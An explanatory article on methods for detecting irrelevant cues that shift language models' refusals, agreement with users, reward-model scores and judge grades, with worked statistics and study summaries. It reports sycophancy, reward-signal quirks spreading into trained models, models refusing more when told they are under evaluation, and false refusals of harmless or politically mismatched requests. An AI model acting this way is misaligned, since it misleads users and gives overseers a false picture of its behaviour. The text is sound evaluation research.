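# Finding the irrelevant cues behind language models' refusals, agreement and scores

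## What makes a cue irrelevant to a safety decision?

An irrelevant cue is a feature of the input that changes a language model's decision although, given the decision's stated purpose, it should not. For example, in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to act as a loan officer and gave it two versions of an application from Miguel Garcia. The versions differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, but the model rejected one and approved the other.

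Its written reasoning didn't mention religion in either case. The model called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one version and said creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. One such pair could be chance, because a model may answer the same question differently on two runs, but over 2,500 applications Claude Sonnet 4 approved those with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often. So the sentence changed some decisions, and someone who read only the explanation of this one couldn't have noticed. These results don't show whether the decisions should have changed. Most readers will assume they shouldn't have, because they already believe a lender shouldn't consider an applicant's faith, but the answer is less obvious for other cues.

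### Four decisions and the training behind them

A loan verdict is a convenient example because it is a plain yes or no, but four other decisions bear more directly on the safety of language models. The first is whether to refuse a request. A model should refuse to help with a poisoning, but refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer program would be a false refusal, because the model should have met that request. The second is whether to agree with a user. When a model agrees or flatters at the expense of accuracy or honest judgement, researchers call it sycophancy. In the third and fourth, a reward model or an LLM judge assesses the quality of answers. A reward model is trained on human preferences to score answers, and developers use its scores to train other models. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade answers or to choose the better of two.

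Human preferences shape all four. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like better. Developers train a reward model on these choices. In a common design, the Bradley–Terry model, each answer *a* gets a number *R(a)*, and the gap between two numbers sets the predicted chance that a person would choose *a* over *b*:

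P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(a) − R(b))))

If two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. If their scores differ by 2, the higher-scoring answer has about an 88% chance of being preferred. The developers then have a language model write answers, use the reward model to score them, and adjust the language model towards the answers that scored well.

A language model learns to refuse dangerous requests if the people who compared answers preferred a polite refusal to dangerous instructions, and it learns to agree with users if those people preferred to hear their own opinions confirmed. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) argue that training can favour rapport over truth wherever it rewards user satisfaction. But the scores don't determine which feature of a prompt should trigger the behaviour. A word that often occurs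 in harmful requests may predict the reward for refusing almost as well as the harm does. LLM judges are usually trained in the same kind of way, so their grading can show the same biases.

An error in one model's scores can therefore become a habit in another model trained on them. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models, from GPT-5.1 on, increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The cause was a reward signal meant to encourage "Nerdy", an optional personality in ChatGPT. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without those words. As the creature words became more common in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI later found many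 of them in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but still mentioned the creatures more than its predecessor did. These words do little harm, but flattery or confident invention could spread in the same way if a score favoured it.

A bias in a reward model may not carry over to the language model trained with it. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, found that a leading open reward model often gives an answer a higher score when it has extra spaces between the words. A language model that never writes extra spaces is never rewarded for them, so it may never learn to write them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their findings, but think the biases are still worth knowing because it is hard to predict which ones will surface in training.

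### Attributes, pairs and two meanings of "bias"

An attribute is a feature of a text that someone can describe in words and judge present or absent, such as extra spaces, a mention of goblins or a list. Wang and colleagues define an attribute formally as a description paired with a classifier *A*, where *A(x)* is 1 if the text *x* has the feature and 0 if it does not. The classifier can be a simple pattern match or another language model. For refusals and sycophancy, the attribute of interest is usually in what the user writes or its context, while for reward models and judges it is usually in the answer under review.

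Attribute reliance is the dependence of a model's output on an attribute. Researchers show it by comparing the model's outputs on a counterfactual pair, meaning two versions of a text that differ, as nearly as possible, only in that attribute. The two Garcia applications are such a pair. Researchers have applied the same idea to images. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) found a vision model that recognises teachers by the classroom behind them.

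When a pair of this kind keeps producing different decisions, researchers tend to call the model biased, but they define bias differently. Arcuschin and colleagues use the word for a systematic shift in decisions that an attribute causes, and they let users of their method decide whether the shift is improper. Wang and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with that one, include a judgment of impropriety in their definition. They count an attribute as a bias only if the reward model prefers answers that have it and an LLM judge, standing in for human opinion, prefers answers that lack it.

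That lets a computer check whether an attribute is undesirable, but a second language model now makes the judgment, so the check misses any bad preference the two models share. Wang and colleagues also reviewed the results by hand and removed attributes that people would not mind. Their final list of 17 candidates still includes a suggestion to see a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress, in replies to users who want a conspiracy theory affirmed. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a reward model that rewards this advice is flawed.

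The descriptive sense is the better starting point because it separates a question that experiments can settle from one they cannot. Li, Barry and colleagues' definition of sycophancy involves both kinds of question. They call a response sycophantic only if the user gives a cue (such as a belief or a claim to expertise), the model shifts towards it, and the shift compromises what they call epistemic integrity, for instance because the model leaves a false premise uncorrected. A counterfactual pair can establish the shift but not the harm to epistemic integrity. Without that harm, the shift may be ordinary tact or a proper change of mind in response to new evidence.

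### When a cue may count

Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on the purpose of the decision. Suppose a user who mentions being fifteen asks for cocktail recipes. The age is a good reason to answer differently. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), the company's models should take extra care with users aged 13 to 17 on dangerous activities and substances, among other topics. If the same user asks for help with a tax form after a summer job, the age may change the right answer, but it should not change whether the model helps. An experimenter would test both cases the same way and might well measure the same shift in refusals, so the measurement alone cannot show whether the shift is a fault.

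Lending law sorted cues in this way long before language models existed. In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications* sets out what a lender may consider, and it contains three relations that a cue can have to a decision. A lender may not consider religion unless another law permits or requires it. In a case-by-case evaluation, age may count only for what it implies, so a lender may not turn someone down for being 60 but may consider how long the applicant has until retirement and whether the income will support the loan to its end. Income and credit history are legitimate evidence in themselves. The distinctions can be fine. For example, a lender may consider whether there is a telephone in the applicant's home, but not whether there is a telephone listing in the applicant's name.

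The decisions of language models sort in much the same way.

| Decision | Should never matter | Matters only through what it implies | Legitimate evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a loan | Religion | Age | Income, credit history |
| Refusing a request | The user's favourite sports team | Age, profession | The harm the answer could do |
| Agreeing with a user | How often the user repeats a claim | The user's claim to be an expert | A new fact or a sound argument |
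| Scoring or judging an answer | Extra spaces between words | A confident tone | Whether the answer is correct |

Some irrelevant cues change a model's behavior in ways that look like improvements. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports that models refused more often when a note before the prompt said the conversation was a scored AI safety evaluation. Averaged over four models and six languages, refusals of harmful requests rose by 13.8 percentage points and refusals of benign ones by 3.9. The note is irrelevant because it changes neither the request nor the harm an answer could do. Ordinary users send no such note, so a safety test that included one would make these models look more careful than they are.

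Cues that matter because of what they imply are harder to handle, since a model can give them too much weight as well as too little. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) took multiple-choice questions that a model had first answered correctly and added a claim that someone else had chosen a particular wrong option. The models switched to that option in 41.1% of cases when the claim named an expert and in 12.5% when it named a majority. Ravikiran and Vohra rightly do not call all such deference irrational, because an expert's disagreement is normally a reason to think again. How good a reason it is depends on whether an expert really holds that view, which the model cannot tell from the claim alone.

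A model can also go wrong by ignoring legitimate evidence. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models conflicting reports from two sources, one with a better record of accuracy, and then swapped the records. Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, yet the swap had no net effect on which report it backed. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time, and its choice followed the record completely. The records hardly affected Qwen3.5-27B's choices, but the order in which the text presented events shifted them by 43.7 points. Testing only for unwanted sensitivity would reveal the effect of order but not the failure to use the records.

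### Who decides

Deciding which of these columns a cue belongs in requires a standard from outside the experiment. Developers sometimes publish such a standard for refusals. OpenAI has described its Model Spec, which sets out rules for its models' behaviour, as meant to cover all the reasons its models should refuse. If a cue shifts refusals but is unrelated to all of those reasons, it is irrelevant by the company's own account. This gives a test a firm basis, but only for OpenAI's models and only if one accepts the company's reasons.

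Fairness tests also set such standards, often without much discussion. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) gives the example of DiscrimEval, a discrimination test on which a model should treat people alike if they differ only in age, gender or race, whether the decision is about approving a loan or going on a date. Few people would object to this standard for loans, but many would for dates. Equal treatment can also be the wrong standard altogether, and the same word can be relevant in one line of a document and irrelevant in the next. Stanford HAI's *AI's Fairness Problem*, an article about that research, points out that a résumé screening tool should be able to distinguish a "Women in STEM" group from a "Men in STEM" group, because they mean different things, but should treat women's and men's tennis alike.

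The standard for judging a cue can also change while a model's behaviour stays the same. On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a revision of its lending rules that took effect on July 21 and removed the "effects test", as Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* explains. Under that test, a practice that was neutral on its face could still be discriminatory because of its results. The wording had stood largely unchanged since 1977, according to NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, a critical account from a consumer law group. In the loan study, two of Google's Gemma models approved applications in flawless English more often than the same applications with grammatical errors. Under the old wording, someone could have argued that this preference falls harder on applicants born abroad. The new wording covers a neutral criterion only if somebody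 designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a protected group.

### Testing a cue and searching for one

Most of what researchers know about irrelevant cues comes from tests of cues that someone had already thought of. A researcher who suspects that a name or a stated religion sways a model writes pairs of prompts that differ in that cue and measures the shift. This can give a clear answer about the cue tested but not about any other, and researchers are unlikely to think of testing a cue like triple spaces.

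A search begins without that list. A language model reads a sample of inputs, or of answers with their scores, and proposes attributes that might be making a difference. The system then tests each one on counterfactual pairs and keeps those that affect the result. Besides the triple spaces, such searches have found a hiring preference for applicants who speak Spanish, for a job that did not require it. A search that tests a hundred attributes will find some that seem to matter by chance, unless its statistics account for the number of tests. It also cannot find an attribute that the model did not propose.

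Searching also changes when someone has to judge relevance. Someone who tests for religious bias has already decided that religion should not count, so they know how to interpret a positive result. A search may return religion alongside a formal tone or good English, and somebody then has to decide which of these are faults. Some of that judgement can enter earlier, through the instructions to the model that proposes the cues. Arcuschin and colleagues told theirs to pay special attention to factors that should not influence the outcome. Wang and colleagues did not tell theirs that it was looking for biases, because they feared it would then propose biases that people had already written about.

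## How can one show that a cue changed the decision?

Records of past decisions are rarely enough to show that a cue changes a model's decisions, whether a researcher or a search proposed the cue. Suppose a developer finds that, among thousands of answers scored by a reward model, the long ones score higher. The reward model may favour length, or it may favour good answers, since long answers also tend to be more complete. The records would look the same in either case. Collecting more of them wouldn't help, because length and quality would go together in the new records too.

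Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, call this comparison the naive method. For an attribute *W*, such as being long, it gives

naive estimate = (mean score of answers with *W*) − (mean score of answers without *W*)

The quantity they want is the average treatment effect, which is how much the score would change, on average, if one could switch the attribute on or off in each answer and leave the rest alone:

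average treatment effect = average of [*R*(answer with *W*) − *R*(same answer without *W*)]

Each answer exists in only one version, so the experimenter has to write the other to form a counterfactual pair. If an editor pads an answer without changing its substance, any change in its score must come from something else. Padding a short answer and trimming a long one may not change the score by the same amount, so Reber and colleagues also define separate effects for answers that originally have the attribute and answers that originally lack it.

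For several leading reward models of the time, the naive estimate of the effect of length, based on existing records, was much larger than the estimate from edited answers. These results suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive comparisons. They cover only a few models and datasets, so they don't rule out length bias in other reward models, but they do show that records alone can greatly overstate a cue's effect.

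### Measuring the change

For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest measure is the difference in decision rates. Take 400 borderline requests, write each with and without a cue, and send both versions to the target model. Suppose the results are these:

| | Refused without the cue | Answered without the cue |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused with the cue** | 110 | 30 |
| **Answered with the cue** | 10 | 250 |

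The model refuses 140 requests with the cue (35%) and 120 without it (30%), so the effect is 5 percentage points. Only the 40 discordant pairs contribute to it. If *b* is the number of requests that the model refuses only with the cue, *c* the number that it refuses only without the cue, and *n* the number of pairs, then

difference in rates = (*b* − *c*) / *n* = (30 − 10) / 400 = 0.05

McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use in their search, shows how easily chance could produce such a split. If the cue had no effect, each discordant pair would be as likely to fall one way as the other, like a coin toss, and 40 tosses would give about 20 of each. The test statistic measures the distance from an even split:

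(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

A statistic of 10 gives a p-value of about 0.0016, so a cue with no effect would produce a split at least this uneven about 16 times in 10,000. An exact coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of 0.0022. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is about 2 to 8 points.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the 35% and 30% had come from two separate groups of 400 requests, the p-value would be about 0.13, because one group might happen to contain more dangerous requests. A paired test rules out that difference, since both versions contain the same request.

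The test result depends on the total number of discordant pairs as well as the difference between the two kinds. If the model had refused 110 requests only with the cue and 90 only without it, the effect would still be 5 points, but the statistic would be 2 and the p-value about 0.16. Half of all decisions would have changed, mostly in ways that cancel out. Some studies report this share, (*b* + *c*) / *n*, as the flip rate, which measures how unstable the decisions are but not whether the cue pushes them in one direction.

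A reward model gives a number instead of a decision, so the natural measure is the mean reward difference, which Wang and colleagues call bias strength:

*R(A)* = average of [*R*(*x*, answer with *A*) − *R*(*x*, answer without *A*)]

Here *x* is the user's prompt, and the average runs over many prompts and pairs. A t-test on the individual differences shows whether the average is distinguishable from zero. Reward models use different scales, so a difference of 0.5 may be large for one and trivial for another. Reber and colleagues express effects in standard deviations to compare models.

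An LLM judge that picks the better of two answers gives only a preference. Its win rate for an attribute is the share of pairs in which it prefers the answer with the attribute, counting a tie as half. If a judge prefers that answer in 20 of 100 pairs and calls 10 a tie, the win rate is 0.25. A judge with no preference for the attribute would score 0.5 if the experimenter balances the order of the answers. Balancing is needed because many judges favour one position.

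### Changes that any edit would cause

Random variation between runs of the same prompt adds discordant pairs about equally in both directions, so it makes a real effect harder to detect but does not create a false one on average. Running each version several times and comparing the refusal rates reduces this noise.

Models also react to harmless changes in wording, which repeated runs don't control for. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence and kept its meaning, the model changed 14.1% of its answers. These similar rates give no reason to think the model is especially sensitive to gender.

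The rewording is a placebo edit, which changes the text as much as the real edit does but leaves the attribute alone. The two edits must match in size because larger edits flip more decisions. Yang and colleagues tested paraphrases of different sizes on a small Llama model. For two of three questions about patient care, the flip rate rose from 5 or 6% when the paraphrase changed 5% of the text's tokens (the word pieces that a model reads) to 13 or 14% when it changed 60%. If the placebo rewrote the whole request, a one-word cue would look harmless by comparison.

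They then reanalysed MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators had concluded that a patient's gender and writing style sway models more than they sway human experts. When they compared the edits with matched paraphrases, only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. All five involved the smaller of two models and colourful language, such as exclamation marks and "really". Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than repeated runs of the same prompt would explain, but in 12 of those the change was no larger than the effect of a paraphrase.

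Gender may still have an effect. The reanalysis used only 100 patient descriptions, too few to detect small effects reliably, and some paraphrases may have altered the meaning slightly, which would make an effect of the gender edit harder to distinguish. Most of the tests also ignored direction, so they could have missed a cue that pushes decisions consistently one way, since paraphrases push them both ways. When Yang and colleagues swapped the gender in short biographies and measured direction, they found a bias. Making a biography female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of answering "professor" instead of "nurse" by about 0.5. The swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, because for most biographies the model favored one answer too strongly for a shift of that size to change it.

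For refusals, then, it makes sense to compare net shifts and not just flip rates. Suppose adding a neutral sentence of the same length to the 400 requests makes the model refuse 18 it would otherwise answer and answer 10 it would otherwise refuse. The net shift is 8 requests, or 2 percentage points, so only 3 of the original 5 points can be attributed to the cue.

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, build this subtraction into their measure of how much models that answer questions about images rely on a cue. To test reliance on written text, they measured the error rate when a sentence pasted onto a picture denied that a visible object was there, then subtracted the error rate when the pasted sentence agreed with the picture. Both pictures contain added text, so the difference isolates the effect of what the text says. They also erased objects from pictures, and on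 two models placebo edits shifted the answers about a tenth as much as the erasures did.

### Rewriters that change too much

Search-and-replace can swap a name, but making an answer more confident or a request more formal takes a rewriter, and rewriters rarely change only what the instruction names. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever else they asked it to do. If the original contains typos and the rewrite doesn't, the typos could explain a different decision instead of the intended change.

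The problem appears with an attribute that should have almost no effect on the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. One review began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, "Great to see some of my favorite stars", and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with "It" again, the typos did not return and the score stayed at −5.6.

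RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) uses this second rewrite. It compares the rewrite with the rewrite of the rewrite and leaves the original out. If Re(*y*, 1) is answer *y* after a rewrite that adds the attribute, and Re(*y*, 0) after one that removes it, the effect for a single answer is

- *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 0), 1)) − *R*(Re(*y*, 0)) if the original has the attribute
- *R*(Re(*y*, 1)) − *R*(Re(Re(*y*, 1), 0)) if it doesn't

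RATE averages these differences over all answers. In the review, the result is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, as it should be. Reber and colleagues then added more and more typos to the reviews that started with a vowel. The naive and single-rewrite estimates fell further below zero, while the RATE estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

The proof that RATE gives the right answer on average assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they add the same amount to the score whether or not the attribute is present. Correcting typos fits the first assumption well because GPT-4o does it in both directions, so RATE can remove that side effect. It can't remove side effects that come with the attribute. If a rewriter makes answers longer whenever it makes them friendlier, and shorter whenever it makes them colder,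 the friendly version is always the longer one, and further rewrites won't separate the effect of friendliness from that of length.

Using several rewriters helps separate the effect of an attribute from the habits of one model. Wang and colleagues test their final candidates with rewriters from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, because a bias that appears with all three is more likely to come from the attribute. They also produce both halves of each pair by rewriting, which removes some shared side effects, as RATE does. Still, all three rewriters may make answers longer when they make them friendlier, in which case the bias could come from length instead.

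Another remedy is to check the rewrites and discard the bad ones. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), one Claude model judges each rewrite, and a stronger one tries once to repair any that fail. Automatic checks then confirm, among other things, that the text has changed, that its gender markers match the requested edit and that its length is between 0.75 and 1.3 times the original. Arcuschin and colleagues filter whole attributes. Their LLM judge removed 42% of the candidates because the edits changed more than the attribute in question. Its ratings were within one point of human ratings 80% of the time, so it probably accepted some confounded edits and rejected some clean ones.

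Even a clean edit tests only one way of expressing an attribute. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) had models decide whether to convict a defendant on the basis of a single utterance. When they signalled race through dialect, Saul-7B, a model trained on legal texts, convicted speakers of African American Language 2.9 points more often than speakers of mainstream white English. When they stated the speaker's race outright, it convicted Black speakers 14.7 points less often than white ones. Training may well make a model cautious when race is mentioned explicitly but not when dialect signals it. An experimenter who used only one of these edits would have missed the bias in the opposite direction. It is therefore safer to express an attribute in several ways and report each result, as Arcuschin and colleagues do for gender, using pronouns,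 first names or explicit labels.

### Testing many cues at once

A p-value of 0.0016 is convincing if the researcher tested only one cue, but less so if the cue was the strongest of 50 tested. At the usual threshold of 0.05, 50 cues with no effect would produce 2.5 false alarms on average, and if the tests are independent, there is a 92% chance of at least one.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 50 cues it becomes 0.05 / 50 = 0.001, and the cue in the worked example fails. With 800 requests and the same proportions, the discordant pairs number 60 and 20, and the statistic is

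(60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 1,600 / 80 = 20

The p-value is now about 0.000008, so the cue passes easily. The effect is still 5 points, but it is now based on twice as many requests. The researcher should settle on 800 requests in advance, because testing at 400 and again at 800 makes a false positive more likely unless the thresholds allow for staged testing.

If a search proposes 50 cues, drops 40 after a first look at the decisions and tests the remaining 10 on the same data, the significance threshold should still be divided by 50. It can be divided by 10 only if the final test uses new data. Wang and colleagues use new data by validating on a separate set of prompts. Arcuschin and colleagues have a model propose attributes from 30 inputs, without giving it any decisions, and then test each attribute on up to 2,500.

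Holm's method is slightly more lenient than Bonferroni and gives the same protection against false alarms. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 50, the next with 0.05 / 49 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. In the example with 400 requests, a p-value of 0.0016 would pass only if at least 19 other cues had already passed.

A strict threshold also tends to inflate the effects that pass it, because among cues with equally small true effects, the ones that pass are those that chance exaggerated. Arcuschin and colleagues recommend reading their effects of 3 to 5 points in hiring as lower bounds, partly because the corrections suppress borderline findings. It is reasonable to treat the number of biases found as a lower bound, but selection tends to overstate the size of each one, and only a fresh sample would give an unbiased estimate of it.

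### Cues that work together

Testing one cue at a time can miss cues that matter mainly in combination. Suppose a model refuses 10% of some requests as they stand, 12% if the user mentions a sports team, 13% if the user sounds rushed and 30% if both are true. Separate tests would find effects of 2 and 3 points. Together they should add 5 points, but they add 20. The remaining 15 points are an interaction:

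interaction = 30 − 12 − 13 + 10 = 15 points

A factorial design tests the cues in every combination, which shows whether the effect of one depends on another. Two cues that are either present or absent give four versions of each request, and three give eight. Experiments on sycophancy use such designs to separate the effects of the parts of a user's message that make a model agree. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) uses three factors with three levels each, for 27 conditions, and measures the interaction as the gap between the actual result and the sum of the separate effects. With three factors, that gap also includes any interaction between two of them, so it shows that cues interact but doesn't identify which ones.

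Adding cues also lengthens a prompt, which is a confound. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tests how sellers' claims influence GPT-4o as a shopping assistant. It avoids the confound by giving every prompt three sentences, each containing either a cue (popularity, expert authority or scarcity) or neutral filler. The study found no significant interaction between cues after Holm's correction, but with only six pairs of products, its confidence intervals don't rule out moderate interactions.

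Interactions found in small samples often disappear in larger tests. The pilot for *What Counts as Evidence?* showed a large interaction between a source's quality and its independence. The researchers then ran a larger test, specified in advance, on six Qwen models. Five gave usable results, and none of them confirmed the interaction.

The number of combinations doubles with every cue, so testing all combinations of ten cues takes 1,024 versions of each request. A fractional factorial design tests only a balanced selection of them. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), which studies five changes to the way small language models are built and trained, runs 16 of the 32 combinations. Testing fewer combinations makes some effects impossible to tell apart, a problem called aliasing. With five cues tested this way, an experimenter might see refusals rise but be unable to tell whether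 the cause is the combined effect of two cues or that of the other three.

When there are many cues, one can test random combinations of them and fit a statistical model that adds up their separate effects. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) found that such a model typically explained about three quarters of the variation in language models' answers. The remaining variation includes interactions between cues.

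Global sensitivity measures summarise experiments of this kind. The best known are Sobol' indices, which, as *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) explains, divide the variance of an output among the inputs and their interactions. Each input has two indices:

first-order index of *X* = Var(E[*Y* | *X*]) / Var(*Y*)

total index of *X* = 1 − Var(E[*Y* | all inputs except *X*]) / Var(*Y*)

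Here *Y* is the output, and E[*Y* | *X*] is its average for a given value of *X*. The first-order index is the share of the variance in *Y* that *X* explains by itself, and the total index adds the share from every interaction involving *X*. If all four combinations in the refusal example are equally common, the sports team has a first-order index of 35% and the rushed tone 43%, and their interaction explains the remaining 22%. Adding the interaction to each gives total indices of 57% and 65%. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that an input with a low total index matters little to the decision. An input with a low first-order index can still matter, because a cue might raise refusals in one tone and lower them equally in another. Neither index gives the direction of an effect, and both depend on how often each cue appears in the test, so they can only supplement the difference in rates.

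Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, apply this decomposition to language models that grade 25 items in one prompt. For models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, randomly regrouping the items changed 11 to 22% of decisions on two of their tasks, judging harmful comments and grading short answers. They then varied the order of the neighbouring items, the position of the item and the choice of neighbours in different combinations. Order and position accounted for most of the change in the underlying scores, and the choice of neighbours by itself for 11 to 22% of it. A common remedy is to grade the same batch in several orders and take a majority vote. This averages out order and position but not the choice of neighbours, and after nine orders 52 to 60% of the changed decisions remained. Experimenters who use an LLM judge to score counterfactual pairs should therefore give it each pair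 in a separate prompt.

Xie and Alanwar also show that a small effect on scores can change many decisions. In their model, if half the items fall on each side of the threshold, a context that contributes 1% of the variance in scores flips 4.5% of the decisions, and one that contributes 10% flips 14.4%. The biographies in Yang and colleagues' test were much further from the threshold relative to the size of the shift, so few answers changed. The same cue can therefore have a large effect on borderline requests and almost none on ordinary ones, so an effect in percentage points is hard to interpret without a description of the requests tested.

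## Which details about the user or setting change whether a model helps?

Details about the user or the project they are working on can change how a language model handles a request. Four studies published between 2024 and 2026 give the fullest evidence. In all four, researchers chose the cues by hand, but they tested very different models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 5, and measured different kinds of help, so the cues can't simply be ranked by the size of their effects.

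### Political views and football teams

The oldest study tested only GPT-3.5, so its results are now mostly of historical interest. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) started each conversation with a first-person biography of an invented user, followed by a request the model might refuse. They sent more than 225,000 requests in June 2024.

ChatGPT wrote the biographies itself, five for each kind of user. The users were liberals and conservatives, men and women, members of four ethnic groups, people in three age bands, and fans of every team in the NFL, the American football league. GPT-4o wrote the requests, of which 30 were for left-leaning proposals or arguments, 30 for right-leaning ones, and 45 for information that OpenAI's usage policies restricted, such as how to make a fake online account look legitimate. Li and colleagues kept a request only if the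 model refused it for some of 22 trial biographies and answered it for others. Choosing borderline requests made the experiment more sensitive, but it also made the refusal rates a poor guide to how often the model refuses everyday requests.

GPT-4o then judged whether each response answered the question. If the model told a would-be cheat to study harder, that counted as a refusal even without an apology. The political requests gave the clearest result:

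| Share of requests refused | Conservative users | Liberal users |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning requests | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning requests | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 refused more often when the request clashed with the user's declared politics, and the gap was much wider for some requests. When asked for a policy to arm all teachers and school staff, it refused liberal users 37 times out of 50 and never refused conservative users. Li and colleagues describe these refusals as sycophantic because they spare users a position that those users would probably dislike. A user's politics is a poor reason to refuse, because people often want to see the case for the other side, even if only to argue against it.

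When users asked for restricted information, the model refused women more often than men, and Asian-American users more often than any other ethnic group. Users' declared politics made no significant difference overall.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the model treated other facts about a user as signs of their politics. They compared the pattern of refusals for each biography *q* with the average patterns for conservatives and liberals:

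guardrail conservatism = average over *q* of [ρ(*r_q*, *r_C*) − ρ(*r_q*, *r_L*)]

Here *r_q* lists the refusal rates for that biography on every request, *r_C* and *r_L* are the average lists for conservative and liberal users, and ρ is the Pearson correlation. A high score means the model refused this user roughly what it refused conservatives. Men scored higher than women, white users higher than Black users, and older users higher than younger ones, as American voting patterns would suggest. The score for a team's fans correlated at 0.42 with how Republican its real fans are, and the model treated Dallas Cowboys fans much like declared conservatives. The model refused Los Angeles Chargers fans most often in every category. It refused them 5% more than Philadelphia Eagles fans on restricted information, 7% more on right-leaning requests and 10% more on left-leaning ones.

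Li and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies are the weak point. They reflect ChatGPT's stereotypes, not real people. The Asian-American and Hispanic biographies always named the country the family came from, while the Black and white ones often didn't, so a gap between ethnic groups could come from the mention of immigration instead of ethnicity. Also, only the women's biographies mentioned gender. When Li and colleagues compared two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group, refusals of requests for restricted information differed significantly between them, but refusals of political requests did not.

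This casts doubt on the Chargers result in particular. One of the 32 teams has to come top, and the same five biographies represented Chargers fans throughout, so coming top in all three categories doesn't count as three independent results. The evidence for an effect of declared politics is much stronger. The gaps are about 30 points, and they reverse when the politics of the request reverses. An odd phrase that simply made the model warier of some users would have raised refusals for requests of either political leaning.

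### Whose identity the prompt mentions

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (*No for Some, Yes for Others*, 2025) asked how much a persona matters compared with an experimenter's other choices. They tested 15 personas on 16 open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, whether a text is polite, or whether a text is offensive. The researchers wrote each prompt in nine versions, which differed in phrasing and in how strictly the model had to answer with only a label. They drew a balanced random sample of about 127,000 prompts per model from all these combinations. They counted every refusal as false because labelling a text is harmless.

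They found that the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Their measure, which is related to the Sobol' indices, is the average shift in the distribution of outcomes when the value of one factor is known. For a yes-or-no outcome such as refusal, this reduces to differences in refusal rates.

| Factor | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
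| Model, on the offensiveness task | 0% (Qwen2.5-32B) | 87.4% (Llama2-13B) |
| Task, averaged over models | 1.4% (does one sentence follow from another?) | 14.7% (offensiveness) |
| Persona, averaged over models | 4.2% (able-bodied person) | 14.7% (Black person) |

A logistic regression found similar effects. Changing the task from logic to offensiveness multiplied the odds of refusal by about 64, and changing the persona from an atheist to a Black person multiplied them by about 14. The odds of refusal under the strictest wordings were about a seventh of those under the most open wording.

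The low rank for wording is misleading for some models. Gemma2-9B refused 39.7% of the offensiveness prompts that left the form of the answer open, but 13.2% across all three answer formats. The second figure is almost exactly a third of the first, so nearly all its refusals must have come from the open prompts. It also refused almost nothing when the prompt mentioned no persona, and Qwen1.5-32B behaved the same way. When these models refused, the prompt almost always both named a persona and left the form of the answer open. A ranking of separate factors can't show this kind of interaction.

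Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas, which somewhat tempers the GPT-3.5 study. Six of the 16 models almost never refused an offensiveness prompt, with or without a persona, and refusals became much rarer from Llama 2 to Llama 3.2, so other models may not behave like GPT-3.5. But the ranking compares models whose refusal rates run from 0 to 87%, so the choice of model was bound to matter a great deal. A company that has already chosen its model needs to know how much personas affect that model, and for Llama3-8B the effect was 14 points.

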